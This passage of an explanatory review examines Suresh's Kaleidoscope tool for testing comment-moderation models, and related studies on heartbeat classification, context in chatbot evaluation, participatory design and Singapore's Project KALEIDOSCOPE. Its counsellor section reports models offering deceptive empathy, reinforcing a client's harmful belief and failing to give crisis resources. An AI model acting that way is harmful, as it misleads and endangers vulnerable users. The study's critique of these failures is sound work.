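CheckList could also have found this mistake, since it can add a phrase to existing comments. Ribeiro and colleagues used its templates to show that a sentiment model always rated sentences negative when they described someone as gay or black. But CheckList's users were expected to know how to program, while Kaleidoscope's participants could run the test by filling in a form.

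Another participant's results are better evidence for Kaleidoscope's method. This participant compared sets of homophobic and transphobic attacks and found that the model was 25.3% less likely to moderate the transphobic comments. They then replaced "gay" with "trans" in the homophobic set, and the scores did not change significantly. Someone who had only swapped the words might have concluded that the model treated the two kinds of abuse alike.

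Suresh and colleagues conclude that the two kinds of abuse take different forms in that forum. The way the participant chose the comments could also have contributed to the difference in scores. For example, the homophobic set might have scored higher because it contained more slurs. Reading both sets would help to settle this, but either way the participant had good reason to check the model further before relying on it to detect transphobic abuse.

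### What the study could not measure

The Reddit study had no control group, so it can't show how much of the participants' insight came from Kaleidoscope. They might have learned nearly as much with an ordinary search box and the model's scores. The researchers also demonstrated an example and prompted participants to think about rule-breaking comments, which may itself have helped them.

Ribeiro and colleagues' trial of CheckList shows why this matters. They gave 18 people with experience in language processing two hours to test a model that detects duplicate questions. Those who worked unaided found an average of 2.2 bugs they considered worth fixing. Those who received a list of language skills to test found 5.5, and those who also had CheckList's templates found 6.2. Most of the improvement therefore came with the list, which could fit on a sheet of paper. Without the group that received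 only the list, the researchers might have credited the improvement to the software.

Suresh and colleagues also did not measure whether participants trusted the models appropriately or made better decisions. They say they wanted to watch people use the system and hear them think aloud, and that measures of trust or changed behaviour would mean little until people had used it for a long time. This is a reasonable answer about trust, but a short experiment could still test decisions. Wang and colleagues had each participant label 100 comments before building any filters, then used those labels as a personal standard for judging the results. A similar trial of Kaleidoscope could have moderators label comments and then choose between two models, some using Kaleidoscope and some a simpler tool, and compare how often each group picked the model that better matched their own labels.

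The accuracy of the example sets is uncertain too. Participants usually added whole clusters after skimming a few comments and the most prominent words. Even the slowest pace, 12 minutes for a set of average size, allowed only about six seconds per comment, including the time spent searching. Irrelevant comments can distort the result. If a model flags 80% of real personal attacks but only 10% of other comments, and a fifth of the comments in the set aren't attacks, the measured detection rate will be 66%. Suresh and colleagues suggest that a future version could highlight examples that differ from one another and display features such as length and tone, to give users a better idea of what they have collected. A simpler precaution would be to read 20 or 30 randomly chosen comments from the set before running the test.

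Some participants could not build the sets they wanted. One looked for positive discussions of LGBT topics in r/funny, but the search kept drifting towards negative comments, which were far more common there. Others found too little about China or celebrity news. Suresh and colleagues suggest drawing on another source, which here would mean taking comments from a forum such as r/LGBT. That would provide enough examples, but the test would no longer show how the model handles discussions of the subject in r/funny.

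Several participants also found it hard to judge comments without seeing what they replied to. Leaving out the thread keeps the test fair, since the models' input doesn't include it either. But moderators decide whether a comment breaks the rules by reading it in its conversation. Without the thread, a sarcastic reply may look like an attack, and a moderator could put it in the wrong set.

### Evidence from a heartbeat classifier

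Suresh had already measured the effect of showing people similar examples in another setting. *Intuitively Assessing ML Model Reliability through Example-Based Explanations and Editing Model Inputs* (2021) describes a tool she built with Katie Lewis, John Guttag and Arvind Satyanarayan for doctors who use a model to classify heartbeats. The model sorts recordings of single beats into a normal class and three abnormal ones. It was 98.3% accurate overall, but only about 70% on two of the abnormal classes.

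For each new beat, the tool shows the 50 training beats that the model represents most similarly, with their labels. If the labels disagree or the shapes vary widely, the doctor has a reason to be cautious. The baseline display instead shows the predicted class and its probability, and highlights the parts of the recording that most influenced the prediction.

Eleven physicians and three medical students tried both displays in random order, followed by a version that also let them edit the beat. Each version came with 12 beats, of which the model had classified 8 correctly and 4 incorrectly. The researchers recorded how often participants agreed with the model:

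| Model's prediction | Baseline | Similar examples | Similar examples and editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 0.64 | 0.70 | 0.67 |
| Incorrect | 0.73 | 0.48 | 0.50 |

With the baseline, participants agreed with wrong predictions slightly more often than with correct ones. Half of them first leaned towards the right answer, then persuaded themselves of a wrong one. One physician began to call a beat abnormal, saw that the model had classified it as normal, and found reasons to agree. With similar examples on the screen, participants accepted far fewer wrong predictions and were no more reluctant to accept correct ones.

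The researchers report no significance test. A rough calculation from their standard deviations, which treats the results for the two displays as independent, gives a standard error of about 0.10 for the fall of 0.25 and 0.07 for the rise of 0.06. So the fall is probably real, but the rise could easily be due to chance. Editing produced no clear further benefit.

Less agreement with wrong predictions does not necessarily mean more correct diagnoses. The researchers counted "not sure" as not agreeing, and participants often wanted more information instead of choosing another class. Seeking more information may be the right response in a clinic, but it takes time. Errors would also be much rarer in a clinic than in the study, where the model was wrong about a third of the beats. Doctors might pay less attention to the examples after seeing hundreds of correct predictions.

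The heartbeat result gives some support for showing individual comments beside their scores, as Kaleidoscope does, because it suggests that people with relevant knowledge can use real examples to notice a model's mistakes. But the doctors judged one prediction at a time, while Kaleidoscope's users judge a whole model before anyone installs it. Suresh also notes in her thesis that the heartbeat tool relies on formal training, whereas Kaleidoscope draws on personal experience of a community. Moderators also have to find the examples, group them and choose what to test, which the doctors did not have to do. The heartbeat study therefore can't show whether moderators would choose better models with Kaleidoscope.

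## Does the approach carry over to chatbots?

Kaleidoscope's method of gathering examples would work for a chatbot with little change, but its tests would not. All five depend on the moderation model's score, f(x), or on the resulting decision to flag. A chatbot returns free text, often over several turns, so somebody must first decide what counts as a good answer.

Suresh and colleagues expect the workflow to extend to other fields and kinds of data, as long as there is a suitable embedding and a way to display the examples, but they tested it only on comment moderation. To test a chatbot that answers patients' questions, a clinic could use real messages from patients. A nurse could search for a question about missed doses and gather similar ones into an example set. She could also state what she expects in the answers, such as advice to check with a pharmacist.

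To find out whether the chatbot meets that expectation, the clinic needs a replacement for f. Let y be the chatbot's answer to question x, and let c be the context, which here has to include the person asking. A grade then has the form

g(x, y, c)

and an output test becomes the average of g over the example set. The grader can be a person or another language model, usually called an *automated judge*. Either can make mistakes, so a poor result may come from bad answers or from bad grading.

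The tests for shifts in behaviour need more work. Most chatbots give different answers when someone asks the same question twice, so the clinic would have to collect several answers before and after an edit to separate the edit's effect from ordinary variation. It would also have to decide what should stay the same after each edit. For example, adding "I'm gay" to a question about parking should make no difference, while adding "I'm pregnant" to a question about coffee should lead to a different answer of the same quality.

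Longer conversations add another difficulty because each message depends on the reply before it. If the clinic replays an old conversation to a new chatbot, the patient's second message may respond to something the new chatbot never wrote. A fixed example set can therefore test replies to opening questions, but testing a whole conversation requires real or simulated people.

None of this applies when a forum uses a language model only to answer "remove" or "keep", because the model is then a classifier and an output test works as before.

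### When the right answer depends on who is asking

In a 2025 workshop paper, *Chatbot Evaluation Is (Sometimes) Ill-Posed*, Hopkins, Boggust and Suresh argue that many chatbot failures are *contextualization errors*, in which the chatbot assumes the wrong thing about what the user wants. The answer may be perfectly true and still be no use to the person who asked. They distinguish four sources of such errors:

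| Source | What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic underspecification | The words have more than one meaning | "What is a bank?" could refer to a river or to finance |
| Missing information | The request is clear but lacks something needed to answer it | A user gives the equation x + y = 36 and asks for z |
| Insufficient user constraints | The user leaves their purpose or expectations unstated | A history student and a writer planning a creative retelling both ask for a picture of America's founding fathers |
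| Output ambiguity | Different requests get the same response, or one request gets different responses | A polite but unhappy customer who needs a human agent gets the same automated replies as a customer who is only curious about refunds |

The founding fathers example comes from a real controversy over Google's Gemini, which had produced a racially diverse group of men. Most critics assumed that the user wanted historical accuracy, but the same picture might have been a good answer for the writer. An evaluator who sees only the request and the picture (x and y in the notation above, without c) has to guess which user to judge it for. In mathematical terms, the evaluator's task is *ill-posed*, because the information given does not determine a single solution.

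This problem is smaller for subreddits, because everyone in a forum is subject to the same rules. A moderator can supply the context once for a whole example set. With a general chatbot, the context may change from one user to the next.

Hopkins and colleagues suggest comparing the assumptions that chatbots make with those of different groups of people. They also propose testing whether chatbots should ask for clarification, whether software can warn users that a request is vague, and whether showing several answers helps people notice an ambiguity. Their paper is conceptual, so it doesn't estimate how common these errors are. Its last category is also very broad. Giving the same answer to two differently worded requests is often correct, and is an error only when the difference between them matters.

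### What happens when evaluators get the missing context

In *Contextualized Evaluations* (2024), Malaviya, Chang and colleagues, working independently of Suresh, measured the effect of missing context. They took 3,580 questions from five datasets used to evaluate language models. GPT-4o classed 76% of the questions as open-ended, 19% as subjective and 18% as incomplete, with some questions in more than one class.

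The team generated follow-up questions and answers to serve as context for 1,881 questions that three language models had all classified as too vague. For "Is coffee good for you?", the context might be that the user has high blood pressure. Human checkers considered about 76% of the follow-up questions important.

Evaluators then compared answers from pairs of chatbots under three conditions: neither the evaluators nor the chatbots had the context, only the evaluators had it, or both had it. For each pair and condition, three people judged each of 100 examples, and five automated judges evaluated the full set.

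Agreement, measured as the average share of evaluators who side with the most popular choice, rose with context in every comparison. Among people, it was 66–71% without context and 71–76% with it, but only one of the six increases was statistically significant. Among automated judges, it rose by 3 to 11 percentage points, and all six increases were significant. The human figures are less impressive than they look, because three people choosing at random among "first", "second" and "tie" would score about 63%.

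The rankings changed more. This table shows the lead of the first-named chatbot over the second, in percentage points:

| Pair | Evaluators | No context | Evaluators only | Evaluators and chatbots |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Flash | People | −9 | −10 | +20 |
| | Automated | −14 | +8 | +36 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B | People | +21 | +9 | +31 |
| | Automated | 0 | −10 | +51 |
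| Gemma 2 27B and Jamba 1.5 Large | People | −15 | −13 | +15 |
| | Automated | +16 | −6 | +28 |

The best test of the argument that evaluation is ill-posed is the setup in which only the evaluators saw the context, because the chatbots still wrote their answers without it. People preferred the same chatbot as before in all three pairs. The automated judges changed their preference in all three, although in one pair it had been almost even. Malaviya and colleagues suggest that automated judges check more systematically than people do whether an answer meets each stated condition.

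In two pairs, people reversed their preference only when the chatbots could also use the context. This shows that ordinary benchmarks can fail to measure how well a chatbot adapts to its user, which matters to anyone choosing one. It is weaker evidence that people had misjudged the original answers. The human samples were also small. Gemini's initial 9-point lead over GPT-4o has a margin of error of about 20 points, so people may not have preferred Gemini in the first place.

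Another difference is that language models invented the study's context, whereas Kaleidoscope's users supply their own knowledge of a place.

### Chatbots as counsellors

In *How LLM Counselors Violate Ethical Standards in Mental Health Practice* (2025), Iftikhar, Xiao and colleagues including Suresh studied how language models behave when people instruct them to act as therapists, a setting in which context matters a great deal. Seven peer counsellors from an online support platform took part from May 2023 to October 2024. They were trained in cognitive behavioural therapy (CBT), which helps people examine and change unhelpful thoughts. They wrote instructions telling models to follow CBT, tested them in 110 self-counselling sessions, and met weekly to discuss what went wrong.

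For another 27 sessions, the researchers took clients' messages from public transcripts of conversations with human counsellors and had the models write the counsellors' replies. Three licensed psychologists then looked for ethical violations. The whole study used GPT-3, GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Llama 3.1 and 3.2, and Claude 3 Sonnet and Haiku.

From the counsellors' discussions and the psychologists' reviews, the researchers drew up 15 kinds of violation in five themes:

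- **Lack of contextual adaptation (2 kinds).** A client from the Global South was upset that she had broken her family's rules and hurt her mother. The model replied that other people's actions did not define her worth, which one psychologist said had nothing to do with her culture, religion or values.
- **Poor therapeutic collaboration (4).** A client believed that her father wished she had never been born, and the model reinforced the belief instead of helping her examine it.
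- **Deceptive empathy (2).** Models used phrases such as "I see you", which the practitioners considered misleading from a machine.
- **Unfair discrimination (3).** One counsellor found that messages about female abusers often triggered a warning, while similar messages about men did not.
- **Lack of safety and crisis management (4).** A model told a distressed client that it could not help and gave no crisis line.

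A single helpfulness score could easily hide such failures. The reply about self-worth is kind and fluent, so someone who did not know the client's background might rate it highly. As in Kaleidoscope, people with relevant knowledge started from real examples and worked out the categories as they went.

The study shows that these failures can occur even when trained counsellors write the instructions, but not how often they occur in ordinary use. The peer counsellors were probing for weaknesses and kept changing the instructions, and the 27 transcripts were not a random sample of what people ask chatbots. Iftikhar and colleagues do not report a violation rate for each model. All the models tested date from 2024 or earlier, so the results do not establish how newer ones behave.

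The clients in the 27 simulated sessions could not react to the model, because their messages already existed. The study therefore can't show whether a real client would have objected, explained more or come to harm. It also didn't review human counsellors in the same way, so it doesn't compare the model with the care people might otherwise receive. All the sessions used CBT, and the three psychologists came from one country.

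Some of the categories also depend on contestable judgements. The practitioners regarded any "I understand" from a model as deceptive, but a model that never used such phrases might seem cold, which they also criticized. Another category, "knowledge gaps", covers the risk that users without clinical knowledge will miss bad advice. The researchers anticipate this risk but could not test it, because the study included no patients.

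### Who can shape a general-purpose model?

The peer counsellors could rewrite the models' instructions, but they had no say in how OpenAI, Meta or Anthropic trained the models. Suresh, Tseng and colleagues (2024) had already described this limit in *Participation in the Age of Foundation Models*. A *foundation model* is a general-purpose model that people adapt to many tasks.

They reviewed existing attempts to give the public a say in such models. In the main method, paid workers compare pairs of answers, and developers train the model to produce more of the kind the workers prefer. Anthropic asked about 1,000 US adults to propose and vote on rules for a model, then kept the rules with broad support and left out the more controversial ones. OpenAI recruited outside experts to look for harmful behaviour. In nearly all these schemes, participants gave opinions or discussed particular choices,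 while the company still decided which data to use, what the model was for and whether to release it.

Suresh and colleagues call this limit the *participatory ceiling* and give two reasons for it. Companies have little incentive to share control, and a model meant for everyone can't follow the detailed knowledge of any one group. A teacher can judge the risks of a tutoring program in her own classroom, but her experience is much less useful for deciding whether a model for the whole world should put "being respectful" above "conveying clear intentions".

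Their solution is a layer they call the *subfloor*, between the general model and the particular application. It would serve one field, such as health care or journalism, and could include shared data, adapted models, audits and rules. Non-profit organisations, unions or local governments could own it. The top layer, the *surface*, is a specific use, such as a chatbot at one hospital.

One of their examples is software that transcribes medical appointments. At the subfloor, patient groups could pool recordings of different accents and dialects, use them to improve a shared model and decide which risks to audit. Each clinic could then decide whether to use the model at all and test it on its own patients. This would avoid much of the repeated work that made Suresh's feminicide evaluation hard to extend to other groups. Example sets like Kaleidoscope's would suit this arrangement because a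 field could share the common ones and each site could add its own.

The proposal is still largely untested, and its three case studies are hypothetical. Hospitals may disagree with one another, as subreddits do, so somebody would have to decide which expectations belong in the shared layer. The paper acknowledges that an adapted model also inherits weaknesses from the general one. If the company withdraws or changes the general model, the organisations that built on it may have to repeat their tests.

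Small groups can already influence a chatbot's behaviour by giving it detailed instructions, which doesn't require the developer's permission. This weakens the claim that local knowledge can't affect how a general model behaves. But the counsellors' own instructions did not prevent the failures they found, and instructions give a group no control over the training data or later changes to the model.

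### Project Kaleidoscope in Singapore

A newer system, separate from Suresh's but with almost the same name, tests finished chatbots in a particular organisation. Tan, Jaggi and colleagues (2026), most of them from GovTech, Singapore's government technology agency, describe it in *Project KALEIDOSCOPE*. The paper cites Malaviya and colleagues' study but not the 2023 Kaleidoscope paper.

The user describes the application and who it is for, and can upload the documents it should rely on. The system then generates *personas*, imaginary users who each have a background and a writing style, and produces test questions for them. The questions vary in language, style and whether the documents contain the answer. Users can also write their own personas or upload real questions.

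The system sends the questions to the application and collects the answers. People grade some of the answers (20% by default) against a *rubric*, which is a written criterion with a fixed set of grades. Three automated judges also grade the answers. The system uses a judge's grades only if they agree well enough with the human grades, and it takes a majority vote among the judges that meet this standard. If none does, the system gives no automated score for that rubric.

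The measure of agreement is *macro F1*. For each grade, F1 combines precision (how many of the judge's uses of that grade were right) with recall (how many of the answers that deserved it received it):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Macro F1 is the F1 score averaged over all the grades, and a judge needs more than 0.5 to pass. This is a low bar, since random guessing scores about 0.5 when there are two equally common grades. Suppose people mark 40 answers as good and 10 as bad, and a judge accepts 38 of the good ones but also 6 of the bad ones. Its F1 is 0.90 for "good" and 0.50 for "bad", so it passes with 0.70 despite missing most of the bad answers. It would rate 88% of the answers as good, compared with the 80% that people did. The threshold does exclude a judge that accepts everything, which would score only 0.44 here.

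Tan and colleagues describe the threshold as a local check, and users can change it. In their experiments, two people graded 108 answers on 14 qualities. The best automated judges' agreement with them varied greatly by quality, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.82 for bias but only 0.17 for coherence (0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement). Judges did somewhat better when they graded one quality at a time, which the team tested only for empathy and verbosity.

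In a three-week pilot, eight people tried the system on four applications, including chatbots for finance and human resources. Five of the six who answered a questionnaire said it made evaluation more efficient. People reviewed only about 40 answers in total, or about ten per application, which is too few to measure a judge's reliability with any precision. The pilot had no comparison group and no check on whether the evaluations were correct.

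The testers also complained that too many of the generated questions were unlike those their users would ask. The team responded by making more of the questions typical and adding a setting for informal wording. Suresh's system avoids this problem by starting from real comments, but it needs an existing collection of them, which a new application may not have. Tan and colleagues' system grades single answers, and they leave multi-turn conversations to future work.

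### Reuse of the 2023 system

There is little public sign that anyone has reused Kaleidoscope. Suresh and colleagues put the code online, so others could adapt it, but as of April 2026, no later publication listed by Suresh's lab at Brown University mentioned the system in its title. A project could still have used it without naming it there. Her later work on chatbots, however, used other methods. The counsellor study relied on group discussions and expert review, and the paper on contextualization errors does not cite Kaleidoscope.
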